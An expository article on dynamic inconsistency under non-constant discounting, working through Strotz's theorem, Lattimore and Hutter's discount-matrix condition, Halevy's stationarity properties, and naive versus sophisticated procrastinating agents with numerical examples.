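# Time-consistency and dynamic inconsistency when discount rates change

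## Discounted plans and what it means to keep them

An agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, is dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent, if it plans what it judges best today but later prefers a different plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The cause considered here is discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, often in work on saving, debt and self-control. It also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, because these programs usually discount too.

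### Rewards, policies and discount functions

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step is for the agent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of a person who must eat either pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same dish twice in a row. Suppose pizza is worth 10 after an evening of pasta and 6 after an evening of pizza, and pasta is worth 7 after pizza and 3 after pasta. If the last meal was pasta, eating pizza, pasta and pizza on the next three evenings gives the reward sequence 10, 7, 10, while eating pizza every evening gives 10, 6, 6.

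A policy gives an action for every history, meaning every possible sequence of events so far. "Eat whatever you did not eat yesterday" is a policy. Choosing a dish each day is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state here is yesterday's dish, and what the person ate last week makes no difference. The transitions are certain. If the pizzeria closed without notice one evening in ten, a decision to eat pizza would succeed with probability 0.9, and the agent would compare policies by their expected rewards.

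The discount factor, gamma, is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With gamma = 0.9, the sequence 10, 7, 10 has value 10 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.4, and the sequence 10, 6, 6 has value 20.26. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value.

One reason to discount is that an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, and a gamma below 1 keeps it finite if the rewards are bounded. Lattimore and Hutter add that a constant gamma suits an agent that has a 1 − gamma chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. Interest is another reason to discount money. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent able to borrow and lend at a rate i will have a gamma for money of 1/(1 + i), the value now of a dollar one period away.

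A discount function is the list of weights that an agent gives, at one moment, to rewards at each future date. For gamma = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before. The ratio between successive weights can also change with delay. If a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + 0.2t), the weights are 1, 0.833, 0.714, 0.625 and so on. The discount factor is then 0.833 for the first day of delay, 0.857 for the second, 0.875 for the third, and 0.972 between day 30 and day 31. Economists call this shape hyperbolic, meaning that it is steep at first and flatter later.

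The constant factor became the standard in economics through the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces the idea back to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who in 1889 pictured a person as a referee between satisfactions at different dates, and to Irving Fisher, who in 1930 drew the trade-off for two dates. Samuelson extended it to many dates and replaced the various psychological motives that earlier writers had discussed with a single rate. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson was mainly interested in measuring utility, not in choice over time. He hoped to use the way a person spreads spending over time to work out how much satisfaction a little more income brings.

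Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind, and he denied that the model had any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted it almost at once. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research had shown it to be valid.

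### A reversal in numbers

Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31, and it weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + 0.2t). On day 0, the 100 dollars are worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.29 and the 110 dollars are worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.28, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the 100 dollars are available immediately and count in full, while the 110 dollars are still a day away and are worth 110/1.2 = 91.67. The agent therefore takes the 100 dollars, even though neither the offer nor the discount formula has changed.

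| Day of decision | Value of 100 dollars on day 30 | Value of 110 dollars on day 31 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | wait for 110 |
| 20 | 33.33 | 34.38 | wait for 110 |
| 25 | 50.00 | 50.00 | tie |
| 28 | 71.43 | 68.75 | take 100 |
| 30 | 100.00 | 91.67 | take 100 |

The choice depends on the discount factor for the one day between the two payments. Waiting is better whenever that factor is above 100/110, or about 0.909. The factor is 0.972 on day 0 and falls as the payments get closer, reaching 0.909 on day 25 and 0.833 on day 30.

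A constant discount factor can never produce this switch. On day 0 the agent compares 100 × gamma³⁰ with 110 × gamma³¹. Dividing both sides by gamma³⁰ leaves 100 against 110 × gamma, which is the comparison it faces on day 30. Miller and Yampolskiy give the same argument for any two rewards one period apart. An agent with gamma = 0.95 prefers the 110 dollars on both days, valuing the two rewards at 21.46 and 22.43 on day 0 and at 100 and 104.50 on day 30. An agent with gamma = 0.9 prefers the 100 dollars on both days, with values of 4.24 and 4.20 on day 0 and 100 and 99 on day 30. The second agent is less patient, but its impatience alone does not make it change its preference between day 0 and day 30.

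This argument depends on gamma being the same on day 0 and day 30. Frederick and colleagues note that a person who discounts at a constant rate on each of two dates can still be inconsistent if the rate differs between the dates. For example, an agent with gamma = 0.95 on day 0 and 0.9 on day 30 plans to wait but then takes the 100 dollars, as the hyperbolic agent does.

### What time-consistency means

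Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency in general using a discount matrix, which contains all of an agent's discount functions, with one column for each time at which the agent decides. In the hyperbolic example, the column for day 0 gives day 30 a weight of 0.143 and day 31 a weight of 0.139, while the column for day 30 gives the same dates weights of 1 and 0.833. An environment is the world in which the agent acts, including all the choices and rewards it offers. A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best now is still best at every later time.

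A discount matrix is time-consistent only if the agent keeps its plan in every environment, so a single environment with a reversal is enough to show that the matrix is time-inconsistent. If the larger payment were 200 dollars, the hyperbolic agent would plan to wait (27.78 against 14.29) and would still want to wait on day 30 (166.67 against 100). Its discounting would still be time-inconsistent, because there are other offers that would lead it to change its plan.

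The definition also excludes two familiar reasons for dropping a plan. The first is new information that the plan already allowed for. A person who plans a picnic but stays home because it rains is not inconsistent if the plan was "picnic if dry, home if wet". A policy includes such conditions because it specifies an action for every history, and Lattimore and Hutter compare the actions that are optimal under the agent's different discount functions at the same history. The second is an event that the agent had left out of its model. Such an event may well call for a new plan, but the change is then due to what the agent has learned rather than to its discounting.

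The other explanation is a change in what someone finds rewarding. If the person in the first example goes off pizza, the rewards change and so does the best policy. A plan can allow for the change if the person foresees it. Robert Strotz, the economist who first analysed the problem formally, excluded both explanations in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined someone who chooses the best consumption plan for a period ahead, is free to reconsider it later, and has correct expectations about their future desires and means. He concluded that this person will generally not keep to the plan, and proved that the only exception, among discount functions that depend only on distance from the present, is a constant discount factor.

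In Strotz's account, the discount function keeps its shape while its starting point moves forward with the present, which is known as sliding discounting. He illustrated the point with a glass of champagne that he would drink on 26 September. If the weight he gives that pleasure depends on how many weeks away the date is, it will probably rise as the day draws near. But he might instead give it a special weight because 26 September is his birthday. That weight is the same in June as on the eve of the party, so it gives him no reason to revise anything. Strotz observed that theorists commonly overlooked the difference between the two kinds of weight because it has no consequences as long as they treat the present date as fixed.

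Discounting by distance can cause reversals, but it doesn't always. As their dates approach, all the weights rise in the same proportion if gamma is constant, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, sharpens the distinction by separating three properties of an agent's preferences:

- Stationarity: on any given day, moving two payments by the same number of days never changes which of them the agent prefers.
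- Time invariance: the agent judges payments only by their distance from the day of decision, as if by a stopwatch and not by a calendar.
- Time-consistency: the agent ranks two dated payments in the same way whatever the day of decision.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, an agent whose preferences are stationary and time-invariant might prefer, on day 0, 110 dollars on day 31 to 100 dollars on day 30. By time invariance, on day 30 it will prefer 110 dollars on day 61 to 100 dollars on day 60. By stationarity, it will also prefer 110 dollars on day 31 to 100 dollars on day 30, so it keeps its plan.

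The hyperbolic agent is time-invariant but not stationary, and the agent whose gamma drops from 0.95 to 0.9 is stationary on each day but not time-invariant, so both are inconsistent. But an agent that lacks both properties can still keep its plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular. This preference is not stationary, because it is tied to one date, but the person's later self agrees that wine on day 10 is better than none.

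Time invariance is often an unstated assumption. The studies of people's preference reversals that Frederick and colleagues cite asked subjects about the near and the distant choice at the same time. Their answers imply what they would choose thirty days later only if their discount function, measured from the date of choice, stays the same.

### One agent as a series of selves

What an agent wants on one day can conflict with what it wants on another, so it is convenient to treat the agent as a series of selves. Each self is the agent deciding at a particular time, with the discount function it has then. Strotz compared these selves to brothers who live off an estate. The eldest divides the year's proceeds and cares about all the brothers, though not equally. Each year the eldest dies and the next oldest takes over, with his own favourites. The division can change from year to year even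 if none of the brothers is confused or weak-willed.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent is not irrational, at least in the economist's sense, because each self has orderly preferences and acts on them, and two people are not irrational just because they want different things. Strotz largely agreed. He did not consider it rational to carry out a plan merely because it had once been the best one. But he thought a rational person must take the coming conflict into account, and agents differ in whether and how they do so.

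A naive agent makes the best plan for its present self at every step and wrongly expects to follow it. In the dollar example, it expects for more than three weeks to take the 110 dollars, but then takes the 100. A precommitted policy is the one that is best for the first self, enforced on all later selves. Under this policy, the agent receives the 110 dollars whatever it would prefer on day 30. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later selves' choices and chooses the best action given them. If it cannot bind itself, it knows from day 0 that it will end up with the 100 dollars.

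## Which discount functions leave plans unchanged

Geometric discounting, which is sliding discounting with a constant discount factor, leaves plans unchanged because the weights on all future dates grow by the same factor as time passes. Strotz worked out which discount functions have this property when weights depend only on distance from the present. Lattimore and Hutter later found the condition for discount functions of any kind.

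### Strotz's derivation

Strotz considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume before some final date and who decides at date 0 how to spread it out. The person multiplies the satisfaction at date t by a weight λ(t), with λ(0) = 1. Let m(t) be the marginal utility at date t, meaning the extra satisfaction from consuming slightly more then. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Under the best plan, weighted marginal utility is the same at every date:

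λ(t) × m(t) = constant

If this product were larger in March than in June, the person could do better by moving some consumption from June to March. For the product to stay constant, the weight must fall at the same proportional rate as marginal utility rises. With λ′ and m′ for the rates of change, this means

λ′(t)/λ(t) = −m′(t)/m(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithmic rate of change of the discount function. If it is −0.05 per year at some delay, the weight shrinks by about 5 per cent a year at that delay.

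At a later date s, the person looks at the plan again. Date t is now only t − s away, so its weight is λ(t − s). The best way to spread what is left of the stock meets the same condition with the new weight:

λ′(t − s)/λ(t − s) = −m′(t)/m(t)

Suppose the person still wants to follow the old plan. Consumption at each remaining date is then what it was always going to be, m(t) has not changed, and the two right-hand sides are equal. The left-hand sides must therefore be equal too, for every date s at which the person might reconsider. Letting s be date t itself gives

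λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(0)/λ(0)

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the logarithmic rate of change is the same at every delay. The only functions with a constant logarithmic rate of change and λ(0) = 1 have the form λ(t) = γᵗ, which is geometric discounting. Conversely, if the rate is constant, the conditions at date 0 and date s are the same, so the old plan still satisfies them. Strotz named this the "harmony case".

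Suppose a person has 770 dollars to spend over three years, and satisfaction is the logarithm of spending. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by spending, so the best plan spends in proportion to the weights. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the person plans to spend 440, 220 and 110. A year later 330 dollars are left, the weights for the two remaining years are 1 and 1/2, and the best split is still 220 and 110. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is 420, 210 and 140. A year later 350 dollars are left, the weights are again 1 and 1/2, and the person now wants to spend about 233 and 117 instead of the planned 210 and 140.

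Strotz explained the result with calendar years. With a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 and in 1957, so a person dividing consumption between the two years makes the same decision in either year. Under hyperbolic discounting, this relative importance changes as the years get closer. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) notes that for the function 1/(1 + kt), the discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows.

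The constant rate is the person's own and need not equal the market rate of interest. Strotz warned against confusing his result with the familiar proposition that people adjust their spending until their trade-off between present and future consumption matches the market rate. He also saw no obvious reason for anyone to have such a special discount function. The economist Arthur Pigou had compared people's neglect of the future to a defect in a telescope, and Strotz asked why that defect should take exactly this mathematical form.

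### The condition for any discount matrix

The derivation assumes a single good and a simple budget, but Strotz showed that neither assumption matters much. Satisfaction can depend on many goods and on past or future consumption, and the constraints can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that they do not depend on the decision date. The person still keeps the plan only if the discount function, after shifting forward in time, is a positive multiple of the original.

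Strotz still assumed that one function slides forward with the agent. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), Lattimore and Hutter dropped that assumption and let every self have whatever discount function it likes. They also replaced Strotz's fixed stock with environments that unfold in discrete steps and may involve chance. Let d(s, t) be the weight that the self at date s gives to a reward at date t. These weights make up column s of the discount matrix. The theorem is that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each s, there is a positive number αₛ such that

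d(s, t) = αₛ × d(1, t) for every date t from s onwards

Each column must therefore be a multiple of the first column on the dates still ahead, with the same multiplier for all of those dates. The multiplier can differ between selves. Weights on past dates are irrelevant because no decision can affect those rewards.

One half of the proof shows that the condition is sufficient. The value of a policy is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight. If the self at date s has αₛ times the weights of the self at date 1, it values every continuation αₛ times as much. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so the two selves have the same best policies from date s onwards in every environment.

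The other half shows that the condition is necessary. If column s is not a multiple of column 1 on the remaining dates, we can always construct an environment in which the two selves disagree.

- **One self gives a date no weight and the other does.** The environment offers a choice between nothing and a reward of 1 at that date. One self is indifferent and the other wants the reward, so they do not have the same set of best policies.
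- **Both selves give weight to the same dates.** Since the columns are not multiples, there must be two dates, t₁ and a later t₂, for which the weight of t₂ divided by the weight of t₁ differs between the selves. Let r be the number halfway between the two ratios. The environment offers a reward of r at t₁ or a reward of 1 at t₂. A self prefers the earlier reward if r is above its own ratio and the later reward if r is below it. Since r lies between the ratios, one self takes the earlier reward and the other waits.

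For example, if the ratios are 0.9 and 0.8, r is 0.85. The self with the ratio 0.9 turns down 0.85 at the earlier date because it values the later reward at 0.9, while the self with the ratio 0.8 accepts. The construction works for any two different ratios, but the closer they are, the narrower the range of offers that cause a reversal.

The 2011 version of the paper gives a geometric argument for the same conclusion. A self's weights for two dates form an arrow in the plane. An offer to trade a reward at the earlier date for one at the later date forms another arrow, with the later reward given a minus sign. The self is indifferent when the two arrows are at right angles. Time-consistent selves must be indifferent to the same offers, so their weight arrows are at right angles to the same offer arrows. The weight arrows therefore point in the same direction, and one is a multiple of the other.

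Strotz's result now takes a few lines. If discounting is sliding, the weight that the self at date 2 gives to date t + 1 equals the weight that the self at date 1 gives to date t, because both dates are equally far away:

d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t)

By the theorem, time-consistency also requires

d(2, t + 1) = α₂ × d(1, t + 1)

Together these give d(1, t + 1) = d(1, t)/α₂, so the discounting in the first column is geometric with gamma = 1/α₂.

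### Dates may differ, selves may not

The theorem also shows that we can construct time-consistent discounting from any list of weights for the calendar dates, however irregular, by having every self use that list. Lattimore and Hutter note that every time-consistent discount matrix has this form, apart from the multipliers. The discount factor for the step from date 3 to date 4 can differ greatly from the factor for the step from date 1 to date 2, but all the selves for whom dates 3 and 4 are still ahead must use the same factor for the step between them.

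Suppose an agent can have 10 at date 3 or 12 at date 4. All its selves use a discount factor of 0.9 for the steps from date 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and 0.8 for the step from 3 to 4. Each self gives its own date a weight of 1.

| | Self at date 1 | Self at date 2 | Self at date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of date 1 | 1 | past | past |
| Weight of date 2 | 0.9 | 1 | past |
| Weight of date 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
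| Weight of date 4 | 0.648 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Value of 10 at date 3 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Value of 12 at date 4 | 7.78 | 8.64 | 9.60 |

All three selves choose the 10. Dividing the last two weights in the date 1 column by 0.81 gives the date 3 column, as the theorem requires. The agent's discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.8, but the weights its earlier selves use already include this drop.

Suppose that the self at date 1 uses 0.9 for every step, including the one from date 3 to 4, while the self at date 3 uses 0.8 for that step. At date 1, the 12 at date 4 are worth 12 × 0.729 = 8.75 and the 10 at date 3 are worth 8.10, so the agent plans to wait. At date 3, the 12 are worth only 9.6, so the agent takes the 10. The weights on dates 3 and 4 are 0.81 and 0.729 for the date-1 self and 1 and 0.8 for the date-3 self, and no single multiplier turns one pair into the other. If the earlier self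 knew that the later one would use 0.8, it could predict the reversal, but the two selves would still disagree.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents of this second type. Each self discounts geometrically but has its own constant factor, as might happen when a person thinks more about the future with age. In the paper's example, the factor drops from 0.95 at step 0 to 0.75 at step 1, so the agent first prefers 110 at step 4 but then switches to 100 at step 3. In each column, the ratio between successive weights is that self's factor, so the columns are multiples of each other only if all the factors are equal.

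Gan and colleagues contrast this with hyperbolic discounting, in which every self uses the same sequence of discount factors, but the factors differ from one step to the next. Both kinds of agent change their plans because two selves apply different factors to the step between the same two dates. With hyperbolic discounting, this happens because the sequence starts from each self's present. In the other case, it happens because the agent adopts a new factor.

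An agent can become steadily more patient without ever changing a plan. Lattimore and Hutter's example is power discounting, in which date t, counted from the start of the agent's life, has a weight of t raised to a negative power. With weights of 1/t², the discount factor from date 10 to 11 is 0.83, and the factor from date 100 to 101 is 0.98. The agent looks much further ahead at date 100 than it did at date 10. But at date 10 it already uses 0.98 for the step from date 100 to 101, so it agrees with what its later self will do.

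The shape of a discount function therefore doesn't determine whether plans stay unchanged. The weights 1/t² fall steeply at first and more slowly later, as hyperbolic weights do, but they are tied to fixed dates. *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* gives examples of hyperbolic discount functions that are time consistent, and disputes the common belief, derived from Strotz, that only exponential discounting can be. That belief is correct when the agent always applies the same function to delays measured from the present. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a study of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, makes the claim about this case.

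Drouhin (2020), in *Non-stationary additive utility and time consistency*, gives a matching result in continuous time for a person who saves and consumes over a lifetime. The value of consumption may depend in any way on both the date of decision and the date of consumption. The person is time-consistent if and only if this value is the product of two factors, one depending only on the date of decision and the other only on the date of consumption. The first factor corresponds to the multiplier αₛ. Equivalently, the discount rate at a given date of consumption must not depend on when the person decides.

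### Common discount functions

The table applies the test to commonly used discount functions. For each function, it lists the weight that the self at date s gives to a reward at date t, then the discount factors that the selves at dates 1 and 3 would apply between dates 3 and 4. A single disagreement rules out time-consistency. The functions marked "yes" produce agreement for every pair of dates, not only the pair shown.

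| Discounting | Weight of date t for the self at date s | Factor at date 1 | Factor at date 3 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, gamma = 0.9 | gammaᵗ⁻ˢ | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Fixed lifetime, L = 10 | 1 if t < L, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Power | 1/t² | 0.563 | 0.563 | yes |
| Constant horizon, H = 3 | 1 if t − s < H, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 1/(1 + k(t − s)) | 0.857 | 0.8 | no |
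| Quasi-hyperbolic, beta = 0.8, delta = 0.95 | 1 if t = s, otherwise beta × deltaᵗ⁻ˢ | 0.95 | 0.76 | no |

A fixed lifetime and a constant horizon both count rewards in full up to a cut-off and ignore later ones, but only the fixed lifetime leaves plans unchanged. Its cut-off is a date on which all the agent's selves agree, whereas a constant horizon moves forward one step each time the agent does, so each new self cares about a date that the previous self ignored. Suppose the choice is 10 at date 3 or 12 at date 4. At date 1, an agent with a horizon of three steps plans to take the 10, because date 4 is beyond its horizon. At date 3 both rewards are within the horizon, so it waits for the 12. The agent has become more patient than it planned to be, and in some environments this kind of reversal can lead it to put off a reward for ever.

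A drawback of a fixed lifetime is that someone has to specify its length in advance. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) accept this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which compares agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world with agents that do not. They give all the agents a fixed finite lifetime so that discounting cannot cause them to change their plans.

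Quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies one extra penalty, beta, to every reward that is not immediate, and otherwise discounts geometrically. *Function-coherent gambles* describes this as separating present bias from long-run patience. The selves at dates 1 and 2 both use a factor of 0.95 for the step from date 3 to date 4, because for them rewards at both dates carry the penalty. The self at date 3 multiplies that factor by beta, because for it only the reward at date 4 carries the penalty. Setting beta to 1 removes the penalty and leaves geometric discounting.

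Hyperbolic discounting can also leave an agent with an endless future without a best policy, because the weights 1/(1 + kt) shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. For weights like these, Lattimore and Hutter therefore restrict their results to environments in which the rewards still to come diminish sufficiently as time passes. They also suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes the behaviour very little. The modified weights still depend only on the delay before a reward and are not geometric, so the discounting remains time-inconsistent.

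Without discounting, the sum of rewards is infinite unless the rewards fade, but plans are time-consistent because the agent always gives every date a weight of 1. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argue that an explicit discount function is unnecessary, since the environment's rewards and risks can already encode a preference for getting things early. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but note that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how far ahead it looks.

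### Stationarity, time invariance and time-consistency

Halevy's three properties correspond to three patterns in a discount matrix. Time invariance means that every column contains the same list of weights, starting at that column's own date. This is sliding discounting. Stationarity means that the discount factor within a single column is the same at every step. Time-consistency means that the columns are multiples of each other on the dates still ahead.

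Seen this way, it is clear why any two of the properties imply the third:

- If the columns slide and each has a constant factor, the factor must be the same in all of them. The columns are then multiples of each other, and the agent is time-consistent.
- If each column has a constant factor and the columns are multiples of each other, they must again share one factor. Every self then judges rewards by distance in the same way, and the agent is time-invariant.
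- If the columns slide and are multiples of each other, each must have a constant factor. This is Strotz's theorem, and it makes the agent stationary.

Halevy's own proof uses only rankings of dated payments, without a discount function, so it also covers agents whose preferences do not come from a weighted sum. To show that time invariance and time-consistency imply stationarity, suppose that on day 0 an agent is indifferent between 100 dollars on day 5 and 110 dollars on day 6. By time invariance, on day 10 it will be indifferent between 100 dollars on day 15 and 110 dollars on day 16. By time-consistency, on day 0 it must already be indifferent between those two later payments. Moving both payments by ten days therefore leaves the agent indifferent, and the same argument works for any other number of days.

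Time invariance follows in a similar way. Suppose that on day 0 the agent is indifferent between 100 dollars on day 15 and 110 dollars on day 16. By time-consistency, it is also indifferent between them on day 10. By stationarity, it is then also indifferent on day 10 between 100 dollars on day 25 and 110 dollars on day 26. Those payments are 15 and 16 days away, as the original ones were on day 0, so the agent evaluates the same delays in the same way on both days.

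Time-consistency implies neither of the other two properties. Power discounting is time-consistent but has neither of them, and the same is true of the agent whose selves all use discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the same three steps.

If an agent is time-invariant, any failure of stationarity shows that it is time-inconsistent. Schwarz finds time-consistency somewhat intuitive but not stationarity, and is puzzled that time-consistency seems to imply stationarity given the apparently harmless assumption of time invariance. But time invariance is a strong assumption for anyone who cares about particular dates. Under time invariance, someone who on day 0 wants wine on day 10 would, on day 1, have to want it on day 11 instead.

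Small departures from stationarity are less serious. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that a discount function that nearly satisfies stationarity is close to a geometric one, and relates the distance between them to the size of the violation. The distance is measured by the logarithm of the ratio between their weights. For discount matrices, Lattimore and Hutter similarly bound how much the self at date 1 can lose when later selves have slightly different weights.

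## Replanning at every step and what it costs

A naive agent replans at every step using the discount function it has at that step. If its discounting is time-inconsistent, it can follow a course of action that it did not plan at any step.

### Always stopping next time

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly replanning at every step can turn out, using an agent that may stop at any step and collect a single reward. Stopping earns a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, approaching 1, while waiting earns nothing. The agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it counts the present reward and the next one in full and ignores all later ones.

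At step 1 the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, planning to stop then. At step 2, the reward of 3/4 at step 3 is now within its horizon, so it waits again. The next reward is always larger than the present one, so the agent always plans to stop at the next step, never does, and earns nothing.

A geometric agent with gamma = 0.9 also waits at first, but it keeps to its plan. The table lists the value the agent assigns to each stopping time at each of the first three steps.

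| Stop at step | Reward | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | past | past |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.667 | past |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.6075 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |

Step 3 is the best choice in every column, so the agent stops after two waits and receives 3/4. A more patient agent waits longer, but it still stops eventually under any constant discount factor below 1, because the gain from one more wait shrinks towards zero while the discount for waiting stays the same. With gamma = 0.999, the agent stops at step 31.

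Quasi-hyperbolic discounting causes the opposite mistake here. With beta = 0.8 and delta = 0.95, the agent plans at step 1 to stop at step 4, but at step 2 it takes the reward of 2/3 because that reward is now immediate and beta no longer reduces it. This kind of agent delays too long when acting has an immediate downside.

### Naive procrastination

Suppose that repairing a dripping tap takes effort worth 10, and each day of delay adds a cost of 1 on the following day. An agent with beta = 0.8 and delta = 1 compares a cost of 10 today with 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8 for a repair tomorrow. It postpones the repair, then faces the same comparison the next day and postpones it again. After ten days the dripping has cost as much as the repair, which still hasn't been done. An exponential discounter would not get stuck this way. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* point out that if something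 is worth doing next week, it is worth even more to such an agent to do it now, other things being equal.

In Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's 1999 model of this behaviour, an agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting must do a task once before a deadline. A naive agent expects its later selves to have a beta of 1, so it believes only its present self is tempted to put the task off.

In one of their examples, a person must miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so missing one means losing 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility, depending on the week. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so only the loss from missing the film matters. Beta is 1/2 and there is no other discounting.

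On the first Saturday, the naive person compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5, or 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. On the second Saturday the comparison is 5 against 4, and on the third it is 8 against 6.5, so the person waits both times. On the fourth the person has to write the report, at a cost of 13. A person with a beta of 1 would have written it on the first Saturday at a cost of 3.

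A sophisticated person with the same beta writes the report on the second Saturday. They know they would wait again on the third Saturday, so the real alternative to losing 5 now is losing 13 in two weeks, which counts as 6.5. *Getting rational now or later*, an online essay on the model, concludes more generally that sophisticated procrastinators put things off less than naive ones. The naive person wrongly predicts their own behaviour three times. An agent that adds up rewards for work and play with different discount factors can make the same mistake, always planning to work tomorrow.

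### How large the loss can be

Lattimore and Hutter measure the cost of replanning by the first self's regret, which is the value that the first self gives to its own best plan minus the value that it gives to what the naive agent actually does. They assume that each reward is between 0 and 1. As before, d(k, t) is the weight that the self at date k gives to date t. The difference between two successive selves is

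D(k, k + 1) = the sum of |d(k, t) − d(k + 1, t)| over all dates t from k + 1 onwards

and the bound on the first self's regret is

regret ≤ ε + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

Here ε is any small positive number, and T is the first date for which the rewards from T onward can be worth at most ε in total to the first self.

The bound holds because two plans can differ by at most 1 in their expected reward at any date. Replacing self k's weights with those of self k + 1 can therefore shift the comparison between two plans by at most D(k, k + 1). If the second self abandons the first self's plan for one it likes at least as much, the first self loses at most D(1, 2). The third self may then abandon the second self's plan, which adds at most D(2, 3), and so on.

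The bound is useful only if the selves' weights are on a common scale. For example, a geometric agent never changes its plan, but if each of its selves gives its own date a weight of 1, their weights for the same date differ until we rescale them.

Small errors therefore do little harm. If a computer rounds the weights of a geometric agent, successive selves differ only by the rounding errors, and the regret is at most the sum of those errors. The same reasoning applies to a program that can look only N steps ahead. Each new self counts one date that the previous self ignored, so the bound is less than the total weight of all dates after the first N. For gamma = 0.9, this total is 3.49 when N = 10, 0.05 when N = 50 and less than 0.0003 when N = 100. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

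The agent that never stops has no such protection, because the date that enters its horizon at each step goes from no weight to full weight. Its successive selves therefore differ by a full 1, and the bound exceeds any reward on offer. As the table shows, adding a discount factor of 0.9 within its two-step horizon would make it stop at step 3. Programs that play games such as chess often search to a fixed depth, which is also a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter report that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing with each delay.

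They also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some agents lose almost as much as it allows. In their construction, the agent can start a steady stream of rewards at any step, and the stream is slightly richer the later it starts. Each self gives no weight to the reward at its own date, so it sees no loss in waiting one more step. The agent therefore keeps waiting, and the first self, which would have been happy to start at once, gets nothing of value. With T = 12 and a small parameter of 0.01, the first self loses 9.9 and the bound is 10.02.

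Because the bound is tight, losses can add up from one self to the next. In Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 version of the proof, all the selves differ from each other by the same amount, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps however small that amount is. Guaranteeing a small loss therefore requires the sum of the differences to be small, so a long-lived agent needs a closer match between successive selves than a short-lived one.

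In many ordinary problems the loss is far smaller than the worst case. The person who spread 770 dollars over three years with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 later moved about 23 dollars from the third year to the second. The first self would give up only about 3.40 dollars of the 770 to have the original plan carried out. Foresight would not have reduced this loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) cites a 1968 result by the economist Robert Pollak that when satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, naive and sophisticated people spend exactly the same amounts, although the outcome surprises the naive person.

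### Selling a switch and then a switch back

People often argue that time-inconsistency is irrational because a trader can exploit it. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender traces how Samuelson's convenient formula became a standard of rationality through this argument. Later writers added to Strotz's theorem the claim that a trader can make anyone who reverses a preference lose money.

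Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the earlier dollar example owns a claim to 100 dollars on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 110 dollars on day 31, for a fee of 50 cents. The agent values the exchange at 99 cents, so it accepts. On day 30, the trader offers 100 dollars immediately in exchange for that claim, with a fee of 5 dollars. The agent now values the claim at 91.67 dollars, less than the 95 dollars it would receive after the fee, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 100 dollars it would have had anyway, minus 5.50 dollars in fees.

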